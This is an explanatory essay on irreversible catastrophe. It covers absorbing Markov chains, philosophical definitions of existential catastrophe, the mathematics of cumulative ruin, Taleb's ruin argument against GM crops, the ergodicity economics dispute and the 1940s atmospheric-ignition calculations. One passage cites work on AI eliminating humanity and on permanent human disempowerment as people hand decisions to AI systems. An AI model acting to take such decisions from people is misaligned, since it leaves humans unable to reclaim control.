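# Irreversible catastrophe from powerful technologies

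## What it means for a failure to be permanent

An irreversible catastrophe is a disaster from which there is no return to the earlier condition. Most disasters allow a recovery. The Black Death, for example, killed a large part of Europe's population, but the population later grew well past its old level. Since the first atomic bombs, physicists, philosophers and economists have asked whether powerful technologies (nuclear weapons, engineered organisms, advanced artificial intelligence) could harm humanity as a whole in a way that nobody could repair. The usual name for such an event is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. The subject involves both probability theory, which describes how processes end, and moral philosophy, where most of the disagreements are.

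### A state with no exit

A Markov chain models a system that moves step by step between a fixed set of states, where the chance of each move depends only on the present state. Some chains contain an absorbing state, which the system can enter but never leave. Yashinski (2021), in *Absorbing Markov Chains*, introduces the idea with a tied game of tennis. The score can move between deuce and advantage any number of times, but the game ends once a player is two points ahead, so "won" is an absorbing state.

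A civilisation can collapse repeatedly without any collapse being permanent. *State transitions*, a worked tutorial on Markov chains, models a system that is either prosperous or degraded. At each step, it has a 5% chance of collapsing if it is prosperous and a 1% chance of recovering if it is degraded. In the long run, the system spends five-sixths of its time degraded, but every collapse is eventually followed by a recovery.

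We can now add a state called "lost", which the system has a 0.1% chance of entering at each step it spends in the damaged state. The 0.1% is invented for illustration.

| Present state | Next: normal | Next: damaged | Next: lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Damaged | 1% | 98.9% | 0.1% |
| Lost | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The change is hard to notice at first, because a system that starts in the normal state has a 93% chance of getting through its first hundred steps without reaching the lost state. But one fall in eleven now ends in loss, and the system takes 1,220 steps on average to reach the lost state. The chance that it has avoided loss is under 2% after 5,000 steps and approaches zero as the number of steps grows. The long-run share of time spent in the normal state therefore drops from one step in six to zero. Faster recovery or rarer falls would delay this result, but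 only closing the path to the lost state would prevent it.

LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* lists the questions one can ask about such a chain: whether the process ever reaches an absorbing state, how long it takes, and, if there are several absorbing states, which one it ends in. If every state eventually leads to an absorbing state, the answer to the first question is always yes, and the other two are the informative ones. Mathematically, an absorbing state need not be bad, since a civilisation secure against every threat would also be in one.

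Modellers decide at the start whether to include a state from which there is no recovery. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates civilisations that collapse when they run out of resources or when a random "existential" hazard strikes. They then lie dormant for a while and start again, possibly many times. Because the model always allows a recovery, even the "existential" hazards never cause permanent failure. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) first assumes that biological disasters reduce welfare only in the years when they happen. It then drops that assumption for the worst cases and adds a separate, smaller annual probability of events that end all later progress by killing everyone, or enough people to bring society down completely.

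### What the lost state might be

Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". He distinguishes three cases: extinction, in which no humans survive; unrecoverable collapse, in which humans survive without civilisation; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is fixed in a terrible form. Nick Bostrom, whose papers in the 2000s shaped the debate, likewise wrote in *The Future of Humanity* that an existential catastrophe differs from other disasters in that "a comeback is impossible".

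Of the three, extinction is the most convincing absorbing state. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes completed extinction from the loss of the ability to reproduce while people are still alive. If no technology could restore that ability, humanity would have entered the absorbing state decades before the last death.

Unrecoverable collapse is the doubtful case, even for Bostrom, who found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity would survive but could never rebuild from. All historical collapses were local, and other societies carried on. He thought the survivors might recover even from a pandemic that killed 95% of the world's people. He also thought an endless cycle of collapse and regrowth was unlikely, because its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to kill the species. The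 cycle would eventually end in extinction or a stable state. Sienicki and Sienicki add that recovery need not reproduce today's institutions or technology, as long as people keep, or can restore, the capacity for a viable future. This lower standard for recovery makes unrecoverable collapse even rarer.

A dystopia differs from both in that somebody has to keep it going. It is permanent only if its rulers, or the machinery that serves them, can block every way out for as long as there are people. Sienicki and Sienicki describe permanent disempowerment, a related outcome that looks milder, in which people gradually hand consequential decisions to AI systems and lose any realistic means of taking them back. This could happen without a disaster, and material prosperity might continue.

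### The quarrel over the definition

Existential catastrophe has proved hard to define. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves starts with the simplest candidate, the extinction of the human species, and finds several problems with it. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe runs down, so the definition has to specify "premature" extinction. If humans evolved into another species, or gave way to successors with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being, that need not be a catastrophe. The definition also leaves out societal collapses and dictatorships that worry people for the same reasons.

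Greaves's next candidate definition of an existential catastrophe is any event that in fact destroys most of the value of humanity's future. The difficulty is that an event's status then depends on what happens later. If helping a stranger across a road led, through a century of accidents, to a permanent tyranny, then helping the stranger would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this odd but not fatal to the definition, though it pushes her towards one based on expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability given the evidence.

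Defining catastrophe by expected value raises its own problem, which Greaves illustrates with a case she calls Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and only its inner circle knows that its technology has made its rule permanent. Everyone else still rationally hopes for a revolt. If people later discover the truth, the expected value of the future falls sharply, so under a definition that simply updates on new evidence, the discovery would be the catastrophe. Greaves wants the takeover to be the catastrophe and the discovery to be only evidence of it. She therefore proposes judging an event by what it would cause and ignoring what it would indicate. The example also implies that people could live in an absorbing state for generations without evidence that they were in one.

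Ord and Bostrom define existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential, and Greaves questions what "potential" means. If it means the best future still possible, almost nothing destroys it. She imagines a world dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but has around a 1% chance of being overthrown. Most people would call the takeover an existential catastrophe, even though the best possible future is still open. If potential means how well things would go provided humanity acted as wisely as it could, the definition again misses the dictatorship, because humanity will not be free to act wisely. She argues that the only remaining meaning is expected value. Under the definition she prefers, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently reduces the future's expected value by a large fraction, which might be 50% or 90%, with immediate, painless extinction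 as the baseline for measuring value. She requires the loss to be permanent to exclude a fanciful case in which a brief episode of torture is so vast that it outweighs the rest of the future, but life then returns to normal.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to all of these definitions, which they argue rest on three beliefs that few people hold together: that humans should become something more than human, that the right aim is the greatest total well-being, and that the far future outweighs the present. The clearest evidence is Bostrom's classification, which counts a failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. It would put a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology in the same class as one wiped out by nuclear war. Ord's wording looks neutral because he leaves the content of our potential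 to a long period of later reflection, but Cremer and Kemp answer that one cannot tell what threatens a potential before saying what it is. They also find the definitions too vague for risk assessment, because none specifies how severe the loss must be or how probable its permanence. They note that the press has repeatedly misreported Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as an estimate for extinction.

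They propose separating the questions, with some scholars studying what makes extinction or particular forms of society good or bad, and others studying what makes catastrophe or extinction more likely.

Much of this objection seems right, but it applies more to the word "existential" than to "permanent". Ore, fuel and skill determine whether the survivors of a collapse could smelt iron again, but whether it would be a tragedy if they never did is a moral question, and people who value equality or virtue over industry may answer it differently. The language of absorbing states mostly separates the two questions, because whether a state has an exit is a factual matter. Somebody still has to draw the boundaries between states, however, and an analyst who classes a stable farming society as "lost" has made a moral judgement before calculating anything. Cremer and Kemp accept that agreement is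 widest on extinction, though Greaves points out that some philosophers dissent even there, because they give great weight to suffering or to the harm humans do to animals.

### The arithmetic of survival

Once there is a lost state, small risks behave in a way that intuition handles badly. Suppose that every period carries the same probability p of ruin, a loss that ends the process, so that no later gain can make up for it. The chance of surviving one period is 1 − p. If the periods are independent, the chance of surviving n of them in a row is (1 − p)^n, and so

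chance of ruin after n periods = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a civilisation runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin 10,000 times, its chance of surviving is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of ruin. Adding the risks together gives 100%, which is too high because it counts the risk from later runs even in cases where an earlier run has already destroyed the civilisation. The sum, called the cumulative risk, is still useful because when the individual risks are small, the chance of survival is close to e raised to the power of minus that sum. A cumulative risk of 0.1 leaves about a 90% chance of survival, and a cumulative risk of 3 leaves about 5%.

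If the risk is 1% in the first period and halves in each period after that, it never reaches zero. But the risks add up to only 2%, so the chance of surviving forever is about 98%.

These two cases illustrate a general condition. If no single period brings certain ruin, the chance of surviving indefinitely is greater than zero exactly when the risks have a finite sum. The chance of surviving a period with risk p is 1 − p, which is never larger than e^(−p). The chance of surviving every period therefore cannot exceed e raised to minus the sum of the risks, which is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the risks from some period onwards add up to less than 1. The chance of ruin in those periods cannot exceed the sum of their risks, so some chance of survival remains.

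A falling risk is not always enough to avoid eventual ruin. If the risk is 1% in the first period, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, it falls towards zero, but the sum grows without limit and ruin is eventually certain. It may still be very far off, since the chance of surviving a million periods is about 87%. The finite-sum condition therefore concerns survival over an infinite future. Over any horizon that people plan for, the size of the sum matters more than whether it would converge.

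The formula also assumes that trials are independent, and it can greatly overstate the risk of repetition when they are not. Suppose scientists are 99% sure that an experiment is always harmless, but think there is a 1% chance that it always destroys the world. Running it 10,000 times carries the same 1% risk as running it once, because if the first run is harmless, the later ones will be too.

The chances of surviving separate threats multiply, just as they do for separate periods. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers civilisations that face N independent threats and multiplies the fractions that survive each one. If nothing is known about each threat, so that every survival fraction from none to all is equally likely, the average fraction is one half, and the chance of surviving all N threats is 1 in 2^N. For five threats, that is about 3%. This figure reflects ignorance more than danger,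 and it depends on how the threats are counted, because counting one threat as two would cut the chance of survival in half.

A quantity is ergodic if its average over one long history equals its average over many parallel histories. Where ruin is possible, the two averages generally differ. A thousand imagined civilisations may prosper on average even though any one of them will be ruined if it continues for long enough.

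The "time of perils" is a supposed limited period in which humanity can destroy itself and is not yet secure against doing so. *The Precipice* opens by describing the current level of risk as unsustainable and giving humanity a few centuries either to protect itself or to fail. The idea attracts interest because humanity can have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risk falls. A hazard rate (the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far) that stays above some fixed positive level will eventually end any civilisation.

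### Irreversible in which sense

People call a loss irreversible for at least three reasons. The strictest is that no physical process anyone could start would undo it. Extinction is the standard example. Greaves remarks that a quantum fluctuation might in principle restore humanity down to the last atom, so even physical irreversibility means that the probability of reversal is too small to take into account.

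A loss can also be irreversible because the survivors lack the means to reverse it, even though the laws of nature would permit a recovery. There may be too few people, the accessible fuel may be gone, nobody may remember how the machines worked, or those who want change may have no power to bring it about. This kind of permanence depends on what exists before the loss, so preparation can reduce it, unlike the physical kind.

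A recovery can also come too late for anyone now living. In the two-state chain above, a damaged system has a 1% chance of recovery at each step. If a step is a year, the average wait is a century, and a person who survives the collapse has about a 40% chance of seeing the recovery within fifty years. Bostrom called a recoverable collapse "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Cremer and Kemp object to the priorities that follow from this view, under which a disaster that kills billions but leaves the distant future intact gets comparatively little attention. Such a disaster is not an absorbing state, but that makes little practical difference to the people living through it.

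Whether Greaves's dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow counts as permanent also depends on the time scale. She means 1% over the whole life of the regime, which makes the dictatorship an absorbing state for practical purposes. If the chance were 1% a year, fewer than one such regime in a hundred would last five centuries. The survival formula also applies to tyrannies. A regime can last for ever only if its risks of overthrow over time have a finite sum, so any steady chance of revolt, however small, would eventually end it.

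Permanence in any of these senses is a stronger claim than path dependence, which means that a later outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. A country may drive on the left because of a historical accident and still change sides in a weekend. But in a Markov chain with several absorbing states, which the system cannot leave once it enters, an equally small accident can determine where the system stays forever.

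## The ruin argument and ergodicity: the 2014 call to restrict genetically modified crops

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting on a danger before the evidence is complete. In its best-known version, the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) proposed a stricter rule for a narrower set of dangers. Under this rule, if there is reason to suspect that an action could severely harm the whole public or the global environment, nobody should take it until science is nearly certain that it is safe, and its proponents must supply the proof. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, and his four co-authors based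 the rule on the mathematics of ruin and used it to call for severe limits on genetically modified (GM) crops, whose DNA has been altered directly.

### From ruin to a prohibition

Taleb and colleagues start from the idea that ruin is an absorbing barrier (or absorbing state), as when a gambler loses his whole fortune and can no longer bet. They infer that losing everything is far more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth, because the survivors of a partial loss can rebuild.

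The next premise is that small risks of ruin add up to near certainty if people keep taking them. Someone who accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk as a one-off, and survives it, has the same reason to accept another. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat "any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable".

They then argue that the harm is infinite. Cost-benefit analysis multiplies each possible gain and loss by its probability and compares the totals. A loss that lasts forever adds up to an infinite total over time, and multiplying it by any probability above zero leaves it infinite. No finite benefit can outweigh it, so the comparison no longer works.

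This argument applies only where harm can spread through a whole system and has a fat-tailed distribution, meaning that a single extreme case can dominate the total. Wealth is distributed this way, since one person can own more than billions of others combined. Body weight has a thin tail, because no one is heavy enough to add much to the total for a large group. Where harms are local or thin-tailed, Taleb and colleagues recommend ordinary risk management. They illustrate why scale matters with a coffee cup, which survives millions of small earthquakes but breaks in a single large one.

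How far harm spreads also determines how much people can learn from failure. When a local experiment fails, everyone else can adapt, and Taleb and colleagues think most progress has happened this way. A global failure leaves nobody to learn from it. They also argue that doubt about scientific models should make people more cautious. Someone who distrusts climate models, for example, should expect a wider range of outcomes in both directions, and only the bad end of that range includes ruin.

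### Why crops and not reactors

Taleb and colleagues exempt nuclear power from the principle unless it grows so large that its effects are no longer local. A meltdown can do great damage, but the damage is mostly regional and scientists have studied it extensively, so a country can weigh the costs and benefits of reactors in the usual way. (Taleb disclosed that an association of American nuclear operators paid him for lecturing in 2011.) Taleb and colleagues also exempt vaccination, because they see no systemic risk in it.

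GM crops differ in that they reproduce and can crossbreed with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate the altered genes from the rest. By 2014, almost 90% of the maize and 94% of the soybeans in the United States were genetically modified, so an unnoticed flaw could reach much of the food supply at once. Taleb and colleagues compare this risk with the Irish potato famine, in which reliance on a single crop turned a plant disease into mass starvation.

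Taleb and colleagues see selective breeding, which farmers have practiced for thousands of years, as a slow, local process in which harmful varieties die out before they spread. An engineered variety can go from the laboratory to a large share of all fields without this gradual selection. They reject the argument that the crops would reduce hunger, comparing it to urging the poor to play Russian roulette for money. They attribute hunger to bad policy, such as the American practice of turning more than 40% of the maize crop into ethanol.

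The argument is weakest where it moves from irreversible harm to ruin. A gene that escapes into wild plants may stay there forever without threatening anyone's survival. Taleb and colleagues explain how an error could spread, but describe no chain of events by which a crop would end civilisation. They consider this unnecessary because, they argue, people can tell from the connections within a system that harm could spread, even if nobody knows what form it would take. That test is too broad, because it would also require near-certain proof of safety for international shipping, which carries invasive species and diseases between continents.

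The evidence about the crops themselves has been mostly reassuring. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed more than 900 publications for *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). They found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to health than conventionally bred ones, and no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems. But they warned that long-term ecological changes are hard to measure, and described a serious problem with weeds and insects that had evolved resistance to the herbicides and toxins the crops rely on. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim's 2014 meta-analysis of 147 studies found that GM crops had, on average, raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%.

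Taleb and colleagues anticipated such findings, arguing that surviving a turn at Russian roulette does not show that the gun is safe. This argument holds for a hazard that gives no warning, but fat-tailed harms usually come in many sizes, with small ones far more common than large ones. If GM crops carried a fat-tailed risk to health or harvests, decades of planting over vast areas would probably have produced some medium-sized disasters. Their absence makes an extreme disaster less likely but cannot rule it out.

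The harvests are also far from independent trials, because replanting a modification that has no hidden flaw adds little risk. The danger then depends more on how many new modifications people introduce than on how many seasons they grow old ones.

### Testing certainty and infinity

Repeated exposure to a risk of ruin does not make ruin certain if the risk per exposure falls fast enough. Even when the risk stays constant, the likely time to ruin depends on how often exposure occurs. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per exposure, ruin becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 exposures. A society exposed every day reaches that point in nineteen years, while one exposed once a century takes nearly 700,000 years. Treating ruin as inevitable in both cases ignores most of what a decision-maker would want to know.

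Taleb and colleagues exempt ordinary natural variation from their argument, counting its risk as practically zero because the earth has survived trillions of such variations over three billion years. Their argument is more persuasive as a warning about policies than about single acts, since a society that approves every small risk because it is small would never stop adding risks. But the society could also address this problem by limiting the total risk it will run in a century and then deciding which activities deserve a share.

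The premise that ruin is an infinite harm causes more trouble. It makes a one-in-a-billion risk of ruin exactly as bad as an even chance, which leaves no basis for preferring a safer option to a more dangerous one. It also rules out inaction, because refusing a new crop has a nonzero chance of leading, by some unlikely route through famine and war, to global collapse. Asteroids carry some risk of extinction too, so by the same reasoning humanity should spend everything it has on stopping them.

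The premise that ruin is an infinite loss also conflicts with the claim that small risks add up to certain ruin. Suppose humanity faces a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin every year. Ruin is then certain to come eventually, after 10,000 years on average, so a catastrophe this year would take away about 10,000 years of human history. That loss is vast but finite, as long as later years are worth no more than earlier ones. For the loss to be infinite in this sense, humanity would have to expect an endless future. That requires the yearly risks to fall fast enough for their sum to be finite, in which case ruin is not certain.

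The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already raised the general form of the inaction problem in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argued that the precautionary principle, taken strictly, is paralysing because regulation also carries risks; a ban on GM food, for example, might lead to the deaths of people the food would have saved. He thought people overlook this because they focus on some risks and neglect others, partly because of a mistaken belief that nature is benign.

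Taleb and colleagues reply that their principle covers only systemic harm. A pedestrian who crosses the road at the wrong moment may die, but his mistake does not spread, and others may learn from it. Their argument about nature is statistical and does not assume that nature is kind. Life has survived an enormous number of natural trials, they say, and no new technology has a comparable record. They also think that research finding that people fear rare events too much relies on thin-tailed models, which understate how bad those events can be.

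Limiting the argument to systemic harm deals with the example of the pedestrian, but it gives no guidance when both acting and refraining could harm the whole system. In such cases, Taleb and colleagues prefer removing the source of a threat to adding a new intervention. This is a sensible presumption, but the record they cite, nature's three billion years of trials, supports it only in part. Those trials did not include eight billion people who depend on industrial farming, so leaving that system unchanged is also largely untested.

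A defender could treat extinction as a finite but enormous loss and still keep much of the caution. A small probability of extinction would still outweigh a modest benefit, and options with different probabilities could be ranked again. The case for waiting until researchers know more doesn't depend on infinite harm either. But somebody would have to estimate the probabilities, which Taleb and colleagues hoped to avoid.

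### The coin that enriches the average player

Arguments about ruin also often appeal to ergodicity. In *The ergodicity problem in economics*, the physicist Ole Peters (2019) uses a coin game that is non-ergodic, meaning that the average over many players differs from what one player gets over time. Heads adds 50% to a player's wealth, and tails removes 40%. Average wealth across players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who throws one head and one tail is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of her money. Over a long game, heads and tails come up about equally often, so her wealth shrinks by about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.95).

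Both effects appear after two rounds. A player who starts with $100 has four equally likely results: $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, which is 5% growth per round, yet three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, while the median player has 52 cents and only 14% of players have more than they started with. More than half of the average comes from the luckiest one in 60,000 players.

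This game has no absorbing barrier, so the player with 52 cents can keep playing, and thirteen heads in a row would take her back above $100. She could also have avoided the decline by betting less. If she stakes a quarter of her wealth on each throw, her long-run factor is √(1.125 × 0.9), or about 1.006, and her wealth slowly grows.

Ruin can also occur without any earlier decline in wealth. In one game, each round has a 99% chance of doubling a player's wealth and a 1% chance of taking all of it and ending the game. The player's wealth doubles every round until the one that takes it all. In another game, a player starts with $10 and makes $1 bets that she wins 60% of the time, but she must stop if she runs out of money. Even if she can play forever, her chance of going broke is (0.4 / 0.6)^10, or about 1.7%, because her growing reserve makes later rounds safer.

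| Game | What usually happens | Is there a way back? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 50% or lose 40% | Wealth shrinks; 14% are ahead after 100 rounds | Yes | Smaller stakes |
| Double with 99% probability, otherwise ruin | Wealth soars until ruin; 37% survive 100 rounds | None after ruin | Stopping |
| $1 bets won 60% of the time, starting with $10 | Wealth grows; 98% never go broke | None after going broke | A larger reserve |

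Extinction risk from technology resembles the doubling game more than the coin game. Conditions may improve every year until a catastrophe kills everyone, so a long run of growth is not evidence of safety.

### Peters against the economists

Peters argues that economics has been misled for centuries because it failed to ask about ergodicity. Early theorists assumed that people choose the gamble with the highest average gain. This led to absurd predictions, so in 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people consider how useful money is to them, or its utility, which rises more slowly than the amount. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, each round of the coin game lowers a player's utility by about 0.05 on average, so she declines to play. Bernoulli's proposal became expected utility theory, which Peters regards as a psychological fix for a mathematical error. In his view, averaging over all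 possible outcomes makes sense only if a person can share winnings with copies of herself in parallel universes.

Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, assume instead that people maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time. This gives the same formula as logarithmic utility for gambles that multiply wealth, and the same formula as maximising the average gain for gambles that add or subtract fixed sums. The same person should therefore look cautious when facing the first kind of gamble and bold when facing the second.

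Neuroscientists in Copenhagen, led by Oliver Hulme, tested this prediction. Participants received about $150 in each of two settings and made 312 choices between gambles. In the additive setting, they might choose between a coin toss to win $40 or lose $30 and one to win $30 or lose $20. In the multiplicative setting, they might choose between a coin toss to double their wealth or lose 70% of it and one to gain 30% or lose 20%. Participants were more averse to risk in the multiplicative setting, as Peters's theory predicts.

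Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, dispute both the experiment and the theory. The analysis treated every choice as if its result were paid out immediately, but only ten randomly chosen rounds counted towards a participant's pay, and the experimenters replaced sequences that would have paid less than $0 or more than about $560. Multiplying is also harder than adding, and people avoid gambles whose odds they cannot work out, which could explain the extra caution. In any case, economists have known for decades that people violate expected utility theory, and many now use other models.

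On the theory, Doctor and colleagues answer that expected utility involves no parallel universes. It ranks the options in a choice a person may face only once, and it makes no assumption about averages over time. They also argue that the growth rate is a poor guide to choice. In their example, someone with $10,000 must go through three rounds of one of two processes. The first divides her wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving a tiny fraction of a cent. The second multiplies it by ten each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by 10^200,000. More than 99.9% of the time, the second process leaves her with $10 million, and otherwise with practically nothing. Almost everyone would choose the second, yet the first has the higher average growth rate.

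Someone who maximises average growth must reject any chance of losing everything, however small the chance and however large the gain, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This is the ruin argument's premise of infinite harm in another form, and it leads to the same paralysis if every option carries some risk of ruin.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, considers an investor who divides her money between a safe asset and a risky one. To maximise growth, she should hold a share in the risky asset equal to its expected return minus the safe return, divided by the square of its volatility. Standard theory also divides that share by her risk aversion, so the two answers agree only when her risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility). With an expected return of 7%, a safe return of 2% and a volatility of 20%, every investor should borrow and hold 125% of their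 wealth in the risky asset under the growth rule. Under standard theory, an investor whose risk aversion is 3 would hold about 42%.

Toda's larger complaint is that Peters's approach doesn't answer ordinary questions, such as how much to save and spend over a life with changing income, and so makes too few predictions to count as science. The label "pseudoscience" seems too harsh, because Toda himself derives a testable prediction from the investment problem, and the Copenhagen group tested another.

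Peters (2020) replied briefly to Doctor and colleagues that he saw little disagreement between their position and his. Ford and Kay (2023) continued the dispute in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. They described ergodicity economics as the old rule of maximising growth with a "new metaphysical justification", and argued that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), including Peters, answered that Ford and Kay had wrongly taken the theory to apply only where hardly any uncertainty remains. They also pointed to laboratory experiments in which the predictions of ergodicity economics differ from those of expected utility theory.

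The critics have the stronger case on whether economics depends on a hidden assumption of ergodicity. Expected utility theory can handle the coin game, and the economist Roger Farmer observes in *The Peters Paradox* that a person with logarithmic utility might well think twice about playing it. Whether people adjust their caution to the way gains accumulate is a separate, empirical question, on which the experiments may still support Peters. In *Self-fulfilling prophecies, quasi-non-ergodicity and wealth inequality*, Bouchaud and Farmer reject part of his critique but agree that failures of ergodicity matter, and use the idea to explain the gap between the very rich and everyone else.

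### Doubling the world or ending it

Some writers have applied ergodicity to longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks. Their favourite example is a question that the economist Tyler Cowen put to the philosopher William MacAskill. Each press of a button has a 90% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10% chance of ending the world. Each press therefore multiplies expected happiness by 1.8, so someone who maximises expected happiness should keep pressing. After 200 presses, the chance that the world still exists is about one in 1.4 billion. In a simulation of 500 worlds, the last surviving world ended after 59 rounds.

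The proposed solution is to use expected value for one-off decisions and for gains that add up, and the time average when risks repeat and gains multiply. A longtermist could then refuse to press the button and still judge actions by their consequences.

The main objection is that this argument only restates risk aversion. Risk-neutral people should press the button, because the immense happiness of the rare surviving world outweighs the loss of all the others. Anyone who dislikes that conclusion is not risk-neutral, and expected utility theory already allows for risk aversion. For example, if value rises with the square root of happiness, a button with a 51% chance of doubling happiness and a 49% chance of destroying everything has an expected value of 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, compared with 1 for not pressing it.

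A mild aversion to risk does not stop the longtermist from pressing Cowen's button, however. With the square root and a 90% chance of success, the expected value is about 1.27, so she presses again. She stops only if the value of extra happiness levels off much faster, for instance by approaching a ceiling. Many utilitarians find that hard to accept, because it implies that saving a life matters less when many other people are already doing well.

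The proposed division between single and repeated choices also depends on how a choice is described. Two rounds of Peters's coin game can be described as a single bet with a 25% chance of gaining 125%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of losing 64%. The money and the odds are identical, so a rule that gives different advice for the two descriptions needs further justification. A contributor to *Meetup Notes*, an online discussion of Peters's work, suspected that the approach simply assumes that growth is the goal. That assumption is even harder to defend in ethics than in finance, since the growth rate of happiness is not obviously what anyone should care about.

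### When the past is a poor sample

Non-ergodicity also features in arguments about what people can predict. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (dated October 2026), Landgrebe and Smith argue that organisms, minds and societies are complex systems that keep changing in ways no stable distribution describes. Machine learning uses past data to estimate future errors, which works only if past and future data come from the same distribution. They conclude that no model trained on past data can capture such systems, and that artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible.

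Landgrebe and Smith also use Peters's coin, but concede that it does not generalise to real complex systems. The coin shows that a non-ergodic process can still be easy to forecast, since its odds never change and anyone can calculate the spread of results after 100 rounds. Their argument needs the stronger assumption that the odds themselves change. How far this limits machines is partly an empirical question, and they acknowledge that AI models keep making measurable, if more modest, progress on tests designed to exclude material from the models' training data.

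They dismiss the fear that AI will destroy humanity as hyperbole. But if the past is a poor guide to how complex systems behave, it is also a poor guide to whether they are safe. Taleb and colleagues start from much the same view of what models can predict, but conclude that people should prove a new technology safe before releasing it everywhere.

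## Could a nuclear test ignite the atmosphere? The calculations of 1942–1946

Three years before the first nuclear test, a few American physicists worried that the heat of an atomic explosion might start nuclear fusion in the air. If the reaction spread, it would burn through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone. The physicists faced the kind of demand that Taleb and colleagues would later make, which was to show that a technology was safe before anyone tried it.

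### Teller's question and Compton's number

The first atomic bombs worked by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, needs enormous temperatures. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) reports that Enrico Fermi suggested in 1941 that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In July 1942, Edward Teller, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and several other physicists met at Berkeley to work on a weapon based on this idea. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Teller realised that summer that the same heat might start fusion in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the oceans.

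Bethe, who had worked out the main fusion reactions in the sun, was sceptical from the start. He later recalled that Teller's calculations contained unjustified assumptions, and that a runaway reaction was extremely unlikely without them. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, still thought the danger serious enough to visit his superior, Arthur Compton, at a lake house in Michigan. The summer of 1942 fits better with the Berkeley meeting than July 1943, the date the science writer Philip Ball gives for this visit in Nautilus. Further calculations soon persuaded Teller that the air would not ignite.

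Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The famous figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In her account, Compton decided that the project should continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below that figure, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

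Ball wonders how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of her quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe thought she had misunderstood Compton, and called the claim "nonsense". He wrote that there was no probability to calculate because ignition was "simply impossible". The evidence for Compton's alarm is therefore much better than the evidence for his number. People also misquote the number. A press report quoted in *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) gives it as one in three million, a ninth of the original figure.

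### Energy gained and energy lost

The fullest surviving account of the physics is a report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first nuclear test, took place in New Mexico. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier report in 1943, and it is uncertain how closely the reasoning before the test matched the reasoning in the 1946 report.

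A fire spreads only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller applied the same condition to very hot air. They concentrated on nitrogen, which makes up most of the atmosphere and has less stable nuclei than oxygen. When two nitrogen nuclei move fast enough to overcome their electrical repulsion, they can fuse and release fast particles, which heat the air around them.

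The air loses energy mainly through its electrons, which at this temperature have broken away from their atoms and take up energy from the nuclei. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off radiation, and the air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating the nearby air. The "safety factor" is the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy gain. As long as it stays above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

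Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nuclei with enough energy fused whenever they touched, and that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), although some of the possible reactions release less.

Even with these assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Losses were thousands of times larger than gains in cooler air, but the safety factor fell as the air got hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at just over 10 MeV. That is more than 100 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the sun.

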